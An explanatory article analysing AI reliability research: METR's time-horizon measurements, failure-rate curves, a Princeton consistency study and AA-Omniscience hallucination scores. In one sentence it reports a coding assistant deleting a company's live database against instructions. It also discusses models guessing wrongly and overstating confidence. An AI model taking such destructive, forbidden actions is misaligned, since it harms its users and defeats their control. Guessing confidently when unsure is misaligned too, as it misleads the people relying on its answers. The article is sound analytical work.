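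A different mechanism can produce the same average curve. Suppose a model always fails at 1% of the steps that occur in real work and always succeeds at the rest. A task with 69 randomly chosen steps has a 50% chance of containing none that the model fails at. The average success rate on tasks of $n$ steps is $0.99^n$, the same as if the model slipped at random on 1% of steps. But it completes each task either always or never, like the steady agent in the opening section. Retrying would help if the slips were random, but this model would have to learn the missing skill or hand the step to someone else.

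GPT-5 and other models evidently fall between these extremes. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and called the assumption that all runs are independent "certainly wrong". Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Nguyen and Fithian found the same outcome on every run in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. If runs were independent, about 60% would be expected.

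Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the AI systems. This is more evidence against a constant risk per minute, which would make a 30-minute task far riskier than a 2-minute one. It also means that extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

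### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying failures:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale. If $k = 1$, this is the half-life model. If $k$ is below 1, the risk per minute falls as the task goes on. The estimates of $k$ were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower risk at every point of the task, but their $k$ hardly changed.

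The average curve can't establish that the risk falls within a task, however. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 8 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes:

| Human time | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Prediction from squaring the average in the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 25% | 58% | |
| 2 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 34% |
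| 4 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0% | 25% | 13% |

The average success rate falls more slowly than it would under the half-life model, even though every task has a constant risk of failure, because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks and the remaining successes are mostly on easy ones. Ord warned of this effect in 2025. Zhao proves that a Weibull curve with $k$ below 1 is compatible with a falling, constant or even rising risk within each task, if tasks differ enough in difficulty.

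The choice of curve matters most for users who need very high success rates. For GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of 2 minutes, while a Weibull curve with $k = 0.6$ gives about 7 seconds. METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic, and Ord notes that its 99% horizon is 20 times as long as the Weibull's. The Weibull and log-logistic curves fit the data about equally well. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

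Zhao also tested whether the risk of error at a given step changes when the task is longer. An open model with 8 billion parameters had to calculate a chain of numbers, each from the one before, using lists of coefficients in the prompt. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps began a chain of 48, it got them right in only 573. Most of the difference came from the longer lists in the prompt, even though they added only 144 tokens. A second model also did worse on the longer version. The risk also rose during the task. Squaring each problem's success rate on the first 24 steps gives the success rate expected on all 48 if the risk stayed constant, and the actual rate was about 50 percentage points lower. The task was artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to software work, but the result shows that an agent's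 risk of error can rise as a task goes on.

### When models correct their mistakes

Models can complete longer tasks if they correct their errors. The compounding formula holds only if every mistake is fatal, but a programmer who introduces a bug can run the tests, see the failure and fix it. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps but fixes 90% of those mistakes, only 0.1% of steps cause lasting damage. The task length it can complete half the time then rises from 69 steps to 693, the same gain as making a tenth as many mistakes.

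A model that checks its work can also spoil correct steps. If it wrongly changes 0.5% of them, the achievable task length drops from 693 steps to about 116. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve self-conditioning. A check based on outside evidence, such as a failed test, should do less harm.

People may handle long tasks better than AI agents do. In METR's early data, people completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. If their risk of failure were constant over time, their success rate on 12-hour tasks would be about 6%, but it was above 20%. Ord suggests that people may recover better from earlier errors, though mixing tasks of different difficulty, or people of different ability, would also make the success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

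Zhao's experiment suggests that splitting a long task into shorter ones can limit the rise in errors. When the model received the correct result of step 24 and did the remaining 24 steps as a new task, its error rate fell back to the level of a short task. This approach requires a person or program to confirm the intermediate result. A good set of tests can often do that for software, but confirmation of a sales forecast may come only months after the work is finished.

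## Do newer AI agents complete tasks more reliably?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. Software called a scaffold gives the model a task and carries out the commands it writes, such as commands to run a program or open a web page. The model receives the result of each command before writing the next one, and the loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or tokens.

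Two research groups have followed agents through many releases, using different measures. METR measures the success rate and finds that the length of task an agent can complete doubles every few months. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, measure mainly consistency, calibration and how well agents cope with changed conditions. They find that reliability improved only slightly over two years, even as models became more capable.

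### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* presented a second version of the measure, which uses 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. A program scores each result as a pass or a fail.

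To measure how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals to do it and times them, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, so successes at one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate. Most of the longest tasks depend on such estimates, since METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. A two-hour task is best understood as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

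Each agent attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p = 0.8$ gives an 80% horizon of $h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$, which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when $\beta = 1$ and about a tenth when $\beta = 0.6$.

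### Horizons at 50% and 80% success

Both horizons have grown a lot. The 80% values below for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's, as reported in 2025 by the pseudonymous writer tdko. The values for Claude Opus 4.6 come from METR's March 2026 note on its modelling choices.

| Model | Release | Task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Original | 59 min | 15 min |
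| o3 | April 2025 | Original | 1 h 32 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Original | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Version 1.1 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others. When METR moved to the new suite, its 50% estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, to 3 hours and 34 minutes, without any change to the model.

As an agent's horizon grows, its success rate on tasks of a given length improves by a smaller factor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completes about half of one-hour tasks. Opus 4.6 has a horizon twelve times as long, and its curve implies that it completes about 81% of them, which reduces the failure rate from about 50% to 19%. On that curve, each doubling of the horizon lowers the odds of failure by about a third, so cutting the odds to a tenth takes between five and six doublings.

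METR found that the 50% horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, every 131 days if the trend starts in 2023, and every 89 days if it starts in 2024. At 131 days per doubling, a tenfold cut in the odds of failure would take about two years. These rates also depend on the choice of tasks, and on the original suite the horizon doubled every 165 days since 2023 and every 109 days since 2024.

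The growth rate of AI agents' time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

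### How far to trust the latest figures

By early 2026 the best agents were nearly too capable for the test to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, which contains no task longer than 30 hours.

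METR's March note shows how much the estimates for Opus 4.6 depend on the analysis:

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Treating every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h | over 2 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 51 min |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

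In the second row, improving the agent's results lowers its 50% horizon, which looks absurd. This happens because METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, but agents sometimes fail them. Fitting those failures makes the curve shallower, which shortens the 80% horizon and lengthens the 50% horizon. There are too few very long tasks in the data to correct the curve at those lengths.

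The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from leaving out a handful of public tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor, so the result depends heavily on a few tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine. The correction for errors in task lengths is also very uncertain. METR estimates that a single person's time is within a factor of about three of the true length in 80% of cases, and that an expert's estimate is within a factor of four.

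These problems also make it harder to interpret an apparent divergence between the two horizons. In the table of models, the 50% horizon is about four times the 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ten times for Opus 4.6. This could mean that agents are learning to attempt longer tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. A comment on *METR Time Horizons* notes that the two horizons previously moved together, and relays a suggestion that measurement noise has inflated the recent 50% values.

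METR's analysis supports that suggestion. Of the curves it tried, the one that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit used the same slope for every model. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures. A shared slope makes the ratio between the horizons the same for all models, at about five. The widening gap is therefore poor evidence that progress on short tasks has lagged.

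METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would be hard to measure, but it expects the true trend at higher success rates to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%. The fitted curves can't confirm this. For Opus 4.6, extending METR's standard curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, using the shared slope gives about two minutes, and applying the half-life model to the same 50% horizon gives about ten minutes.

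### Measurements since May 2026

In November, METR added much longer tasks to its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year.

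METR also added work that requires judgement, and models did worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the Princeton study, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

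Internal company data suggest that the horizon is also much shorter in everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate that the best model on 1 September would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks. OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work is 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes, and Google's is 177 times shorter, or about 9 minutes. When Naam compared the same models on METR's tasks and internal work, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

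The comparison mixes different tasks, and Naam extrapolated the METR side from an index instead of measuring it. Real requests also rely on knowledge of the company, and some may be impossible for anyone. But METR's own research would lead us to expect a gap in this direction. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when scoring covered the work as a whole instead of only what a program could check. A 12-hour horizon on METR's suite therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do a day and a half of someone's job.

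A fixed success rate can also be a harsh standard, since people fail long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares agents with METR's human testers, who would complete about 22% of 16-hour tasks, according to a curve fitted to their results. GPT-5 beat the testers on tasks of up to 4.5 hours, although its 50% horizon was about half as long. The length of the longest task on which the best agent beats the testers doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. METR gives this comparison little weight because the testers had weak incentives to finish long tasks, and people with more at stake would be harder to beat.

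### The Princeton tests

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, work with files and combine several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the other 26.

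Every agent attempted each task five times. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The researchers set it to zero where possible, so any remaining differences between runs came from sources such as rounding during parallel calculation. Reasoning models don't offer this setting and ran with their defaults.

The researchers then varied the conditions by rewriting each request in five ways, making tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changing the names and formats of the data that tools returned. They also asked the agents after each task how confident they were, and had a language model check the record for broken rules, such as changing a booking without verifying the customer's identity.

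| What the study measured | Result for newer models |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Noticeably better |
| Rule violations on τ-bench | Markedly fewer |
| Whether confidence separates successes from failures | Generally better on τ-bench, no clear gain on GAIA |
| Same outcome on repeated runs | Still low, with little improvement |
| Success after paraphrasing | Modest gains, with large differences between models |
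| Success despite tool faults or changed formats | Near the maximum for most models, old and new |

An overall score, which leaves out rule violations, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but carried them out in a different order. Their token use also varied widely, especially on GAIA, which makes the cost of a task hard to predict. The most common rule violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds.

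The improvement in calibration is useful but limited, because a well-calibrated agent may still not show its user which results to check. On GAIA, some of the newest models were worse than older ones at telling their successes from their failures.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their runs vary more. Another possible explanation is that smaller models fail the same tasks every time.

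### When a better agent gets a worse score

The Princeton formula for consistency, $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed, scores steady failure as highly as steady success and is lowest at a success rate of 50%. The table assumes that an agent has the same chance of success on every task and that its runs are independent:

| Success rate | Consistency score | Average score from five runs | Tasks completed in all five runs |
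|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.001% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.20 | 3% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.71 | 59% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.97 | 95% |

An agent whose success rate rises from 10% to 50% becomes much more useful, but its consistency score falls to zero. If its success rate then reaches 90%, the score returns to its original value, even though the agent now completes most tasks five times out of five. Real agents do well on some tasks and badly on others, but the score behaves the same way on each task. A task that an old model always failed scores 1, and it scores 0 once a newer model completes it in half its runs.

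Using only five runs adds a smaller distortion. Even an agent that succeeds at random half the time will occasionally get the same result all five times, so measured consistency is too high on average. The error is largest for the least consistent agents, so the measured differences between agents are a fifth smaller than the real ones.

The results on GAIA's three difficulty levels fit this account. Consistency usually rose or fell steadily as tasks became harder, although Rabanser and colleagues had thought that agents might be least consistent on tasks of medium difficulty. The formula predicts that consistency falls when an agent's success rate drops from 90% to 60%, and rises when the rate drops from 40% to 10%.

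Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score, but the Brier score, which makes up a third, has a similar flaw. It compares an agent's stated confidence with what happened. If an agent always states its true success rate, this component is 0.91 at a success rate of 10%, 0.75 at 50% and 0.91 at 90%. Together, the two flaws would lower the overall score by about 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1, as an agent's success rate improved from 10% to 50%. The components for tool faults and changed formats were already near their maximum and could hardly rise.

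The flat overall score is therefore weak evidence that agents have not become more dependable. Some of the study's less prominent findings hold up better. An agent's success rate doesn't mechanically determine how well its confidence separates successes from failures, so GAIA results showing no progress on this measure point to a real weakness. The differences between models when someone rephrases a request hold up for the same reason.

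Reporting the share of tasks completed in all five runs alongside the share completed at least once would help show whether newer agents repeat their successes more dependably. Rabanser and colleagues discuss the gap between the two, which shows that agents often fail tasks they are able to do. The share completed in all five runs rises whenever an agent gets better at repeating its successes, and failing consistently can't raise it.

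### Why not just count successes?

Rabanser and colleagues have good reason to want more than a success rate, which treats a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as equal failures. Replit's coding assistant did delete a company's live database despite instructions not to. Safety standards in other industries set separate limits for the worst outcomes. Aviation's target, for example, is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues similarly keep rule violations out of their overall score so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster.

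How much an agent's failures matter also depends on whether a person checks its work before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful to a programmer who reviews its work, but may be unacceptable in a system that issues refunds without human review. Rabanser and colleagues propose that companies set minimum levels of consistency and safety before they let an agent act alone.

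They also concede several limits. Two sets of tasks cover little of what agents do, and each agent ran in only one scaffold per set, so a different scaffold might give a different profile. The language model that judges rule violations makes mistakes. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the highest success rates. There are also only 26 airline tasks, each worth almost four percentage points, so modest progress on τ-bench would be hard to tell from chance.

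### How both findings can be true

An agent can gain many new abilities while the number of tasks it does erratically stays the same. Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks many times:

| | Always completes | Completes half the time | Never completes | Success rate | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older agent | 4 tasks | 2 tasks | 4 tasks | 50% | 0.8 |
| Newer agent | 7 tasks | 2 tasks | 1 task | 80% | 0.8 |

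METR would record a large improvement, but the Princeton formula would show none. Users can rely on the newer agent for three more tasks but still have to watch it on two, which may be different ones from before.

The choice of tasks also affects measured consistency, because an agent will look more erratic on a test with more tasks near the edge of its ability. On about two thirds of METR's tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, the agent had the same outcome on every run, which would give a consistency score of at least about 0.67. The score over the whole suite should be higher, because many of the shorter and longer tasks are trivial or hopeless for any given agent. The Princeton group, using the same formula, found low consistency in all its models.

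Neither study isolates the effect of compute. METR compares commercial releases that differ in size, data, training method and company, and it chooses a scaffold to suit each model. The 228 tasks in its January suite also have answers that a program can check, and developers have targeted this kind of work with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, possibly for the same reason, and warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

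The Princeton study comes a little closer to isolating the effect of scale, because all its models used the same scaffold on a given set of tasks. Its reasoning models were generally more reliable than their counterparts without reasoning, though their success rates improved more than their reliability did. But reasoning models differ in training as well as in how much they compute for each answer, and the companies have not published the sizes of most of the models. To measure the effect of scale, researchers would have to run the same repeated tests on agents built on models of several sizes, all trained the same way.

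## Do larger models make fewer factual errors?

A model can make fewer factual errors by answering more questions correctly or by declining to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience to measure the two separately. Larger models tend to answer more questions correctly. How often they decline instead of giving a wrong answer seems to depend mainly on how developers train them, although most of the evidence compares commercial models that differ in many ways besides size.

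### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and medicine to software. The current version has 3,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Models answer from memory, without search or other tools. Their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

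Another model then grades each answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is wrong. A response that expresses uncertainty counts as declining to answer.

If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and declined answers, the three main measures are

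$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate ignores every question the model gets right. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, so it can rise even when the model improves:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
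|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60% | 50% | 40 |
| Newer model | 70 | 20 | 10 | 70% | 67% | 50 |

In this invented example, the newer model correctly answers ten questions that the older one declined, and both models give 20 wrong answers. The newer model's hallucination rate is still higher, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly, and that total falls from 40 to 30. Calculating how many false statements a user would see also requires the model's accuracy.

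### Results from autumn 2026

The leading models differ enormously in how often they guess:

| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | about 57% | 12 | 9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | between 65% and 79% | 59% | 12 to 20 | 9 to 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65% | 50% | 17 | 17 |
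| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | 2 | 50 |

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the hallucination rate for GPT-6.2 Astra and ranks the model second to Fable 5.2 in accuracy. The results for Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and those for Fable 5.2 come from its leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The accuracy of Opus 5.5 and the hallucination rate of Fable 5.2 are calculated from their net scores of 48 and 67. The last two columns are calculated from the other figures.

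Fable 5.2 has the best net score of any model, although its hallucination rate is about fourteen times Argon's. On 100 questions, it gives 31 more correct answers than Argon and 10 more wrong ones. Someone who can easily check the answers would probably prefer Fable, but someone who has to act on them unchecked might prefer Argon.

Carbon has more factual knowledge than Argon, which Google released a month earlier, and also guesses more. But Carbon's guessing rate depends on its effort setting, which controls how much it reasons before answering. The rate is 4% at medium effort, about the same as Argon's, and 11% at high effort. Both settings use the same model, so model size can't explain this difference.

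Accuracy correlates strongly with model size on the benchmark described in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro beat the previous most accurate model by 14 percentage points, which Artificial Analysis took as a sign that it was very large. Yet its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, was only 13. Since it answered 53% of the questions correctly, it answered about 40% wrongly.

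The hallucination rate doesn't follow size in the same way. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. Jackson and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 had a higher accuracy, 39%, but a hallucination rate of 81%. General ability didn't reliably predict the results either. MiniMax M2 did well on tests of overall ability but had a high hallucination rate, whereas Llama 3.1 405B, an older and much larger model, did better on AA-Omniscience than its general ability would suggest. These comparisons are between models from different companies, so they don't isolate the effect of size.

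Between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2, accuracy doubled and wrong answers fell from about 49 to 12 in every 100. The hallucination rate fell much less, from 81% to about 57%, so most of the reduction in errors came from higher accuracy. The comparison is approximate because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the questions in October 2026, removing those that had become too easy, adding new ones and correcting ambiguous ones. Net scores fell by 2 points on average, but individual results could change more. For example, Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on the old questions and 4% on the new ones.

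A model's measured hallucination rate depends heavily on the test. On the day it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI first reported a rate of 4.2% and then changed it to 2%, according to Fortune (2026). Later that month, Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model on its AA-Omniscience test. Usually only an expert could answer the test's questions, and the rate is calculated only from the questions the model fails to answer correctly. A user asking everyday questions would see far fewer errors than 51% suggests.

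### Why models don't know some facts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces invented facts to two stages of training, starting with pretraining. A model can work out sums that never appeared in its training text because arithmetic follows rules, but no rule gives a person's birthday. If the model never saw the birthday, one date is about as plausible as another. It still learns to give a date, because people who write about birthdays usually do.

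Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts a model has missed by counting those that appear exactly once in its training text. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of someone's birthday, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the birthday doesn't appear in the other 999, in which case a model trained on them cannot know it. If future questions concern the same mix of people, about 20% will ask for a birthday the model has never seen. It will get nearly all of these wrong, because a random guess has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

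Their theorem implies that, on facts without a pattern, a well-calibrated pretrained model that always answers has an error rate of at least roughly the share of those facts that appeared exactly once in its training text. The number of facts that appeared once matters because it indicates how many similar facts the text left out altogether. A large model may memorise the facts that appeared once, so they are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

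Kalai and Vempala had proved a similar limit in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). It holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. But it gives no statistical reason to expect errors in arithmetic, or in facts that appear many times, such as the titles of well-known books. Both limits apply to a model that always produces an answer. A finished chatbot can answer "I don't know", so the theorems don't make its hallucinations unavoidable.

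More training text helps most with facts that were already fairly common. If mentions are independent and a body of text contains a given fact $m$ times on average, the chance that the fact is missing is $e^{-m}$:

| Average mentions before | Chance the fact is missing | Chance after doubling the text |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 37% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 98% |

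Doubling the training text removes most of the gaps for facts in the second row, but almost none for those in the last row. A larger model may also retain more of its training text. Neither change provides facts that nobody has published or information about events that happened after training.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A model that lacks the knowledge to answer correctly could still decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that models give wrong answers instead because of the training that follows pretraining and the tests that developers use to judge them.

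Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model scores higher on average by guessing than by declining to answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that are graded this way, including MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and the programming test SWE-bench. Artificial Analysis makes the same criticism, but notes that attempts that might fail are useful in other kinds of task, such as programming.

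Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of these established tests. They doubt that extra hallucination tests would do much while the main leaderboards still reward guessing. In their proposal, each question tells the model how many points a wrong answer costs. If the penalty is $k$ and the model's chance of being right is $q$, a guess earns on average

$$q - k(1-q)$$

which is positive only when $q > k/(1+k)$. With a penalty of 1, as in AA-Omniscience's net score, it pays to answer when you are more than 50% sure. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

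Applying these penalties to the autumn results changes the ranking. The scores are approximate because the published percentages are rounded:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Carbon | Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 65 | 58 | 48 |
| 1 | 67 | 48 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 43 | 13 | 44 | 42 |
| 9 | −29 | −91 | 16 | 29 |

Argon, the least accurate of the four models, ranks last with no penalty for mistakes and first with a penalty of 9. It might not rank first on a test that used that penalty, because the other models might decline to answer more often if the instructions stated it.

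New scoring could lead models to decline questions they would otherwise answer wrongly, but it couldn't give them the facts they lack. It could also make them decline too often. A model that declined every question would have scored zero on the original test and ranked fourth of 36, because only three models scored above zero.

A model's score on Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index can fall when it answers more questions correctly. The index includes accuracy, weighted at 10%, and the hallucination rate, weighted at 5%, as separate components. If Fable 5.2 correctly answered one more question in every hundred, one that it now declines, its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. Together, the two changes would slightly lower its overall score. The net score doesn't have this flaw, because one more correct answer always raises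 it.

### Earlier signs that models were guessing more

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information. Larger models, and those with more training from human feedback, gave more correct answers. But they also gave wrong answers to many questions that earlier models had avoided answering, sometimes by replying off topic. Several models gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the questions they didn't answer correctly, and avoided the rest.

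Training partly caused the increase, since the models with the most human feedback were also among the largest. Developers have since shown that they can reverse it. Gemini 4 Argon is far more capable than any model in the 2024 study, and it gives a wrong answer to only 4% of the AA-Omniscience questions it doesn't answer correctly.

OpenAI saw a similar rise in guessing in April 2025 on PersonQA, its internal test of facts about public figures. Its reasoning model o1 had answered 47% of the questions correctly and 16% wrongly. The successor, o3, answered 59% correctly and 33% wrongly. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall.

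If both percentages are shares of all questions, o3 attempted 29 more questions per 100 than o1, giving 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. Grading that counts only right answers would show a 12-point improvement. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the score would have fallen from 31 to 26.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. OpenAI reported that on typical ChatGPT requests, with web search available, its reasoning version was about 80% less likely than o3 to give a response with a factual error. Three months later, without search, the same model had a hallucination rate of 81% on AA-Omniscience, which means it guessed at most of the hard questions it couldn't answer.

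### Are larger models better calibrated?

A model can decline the questions it would probably get wrong only if its confidence at least roughly tracks its accuracy. OpenAI's researchers tested this in 2024 with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o mini, and o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini, which suggests that calibration improves with size. All four models still stated more confidence than their accuracy justified.

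A larger study, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), tested 21 ways of estimating a model's uncertainty on Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 models. It found lower uncertainty in larger models and suggests that this may be a scaling law. Lower uncertainty does not necessarily mean better calibration, however. Suppose a small model is 60% confident on average and right 55% of the time, while a larger one is 80% confident and right 65% of the time. The larger model is more accurate and less uncertain, but it is overconfident by 15 percentage points instead of 5.

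Training after pretraining can also damage calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the pretrained version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on exam questions and that later training made its calibration noticeably worse, with no change in the model's size. Calibration may have partly recovered in newer models, since the Princeton study found that more recent agents were better calibrated.

A model that knows very little can also find it easier to recognise its limits. OpenAI's post on the work of Kalai and colleagues gives the example of a question in Māori. A model that knows no Māori can decline to answer, while one that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough. This may help explain why some very small models have such low hallucination rates.

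### Scale, training and search on the same questions

SimpleQA provides a rough way to compare the effects of a larger model, a greater willingness to decline, and search. OpenAI published all of these results in 2025:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | almost none |
| GPT-4.5 | 62.5% | 37.1% | almost none |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
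| GPT-4o with search | 90% | at most 10% | at most 10% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 88% | at most 12% | at most 12% |

GPT-4.5, a very large model whose launch disappointed many people, made two fifths fewer errors than GPT-4o. Almost all of the improvement came from greater knowledge. By Artificial Analysis' definition, its hallucination rate on these questions would have been about 99%, almost the same as GPT-4o's. Newer data and methods probably contributed to the gain in knowledge, so 24 points is an upper estimate of scale's contribution, assuming those other changes did no harm.

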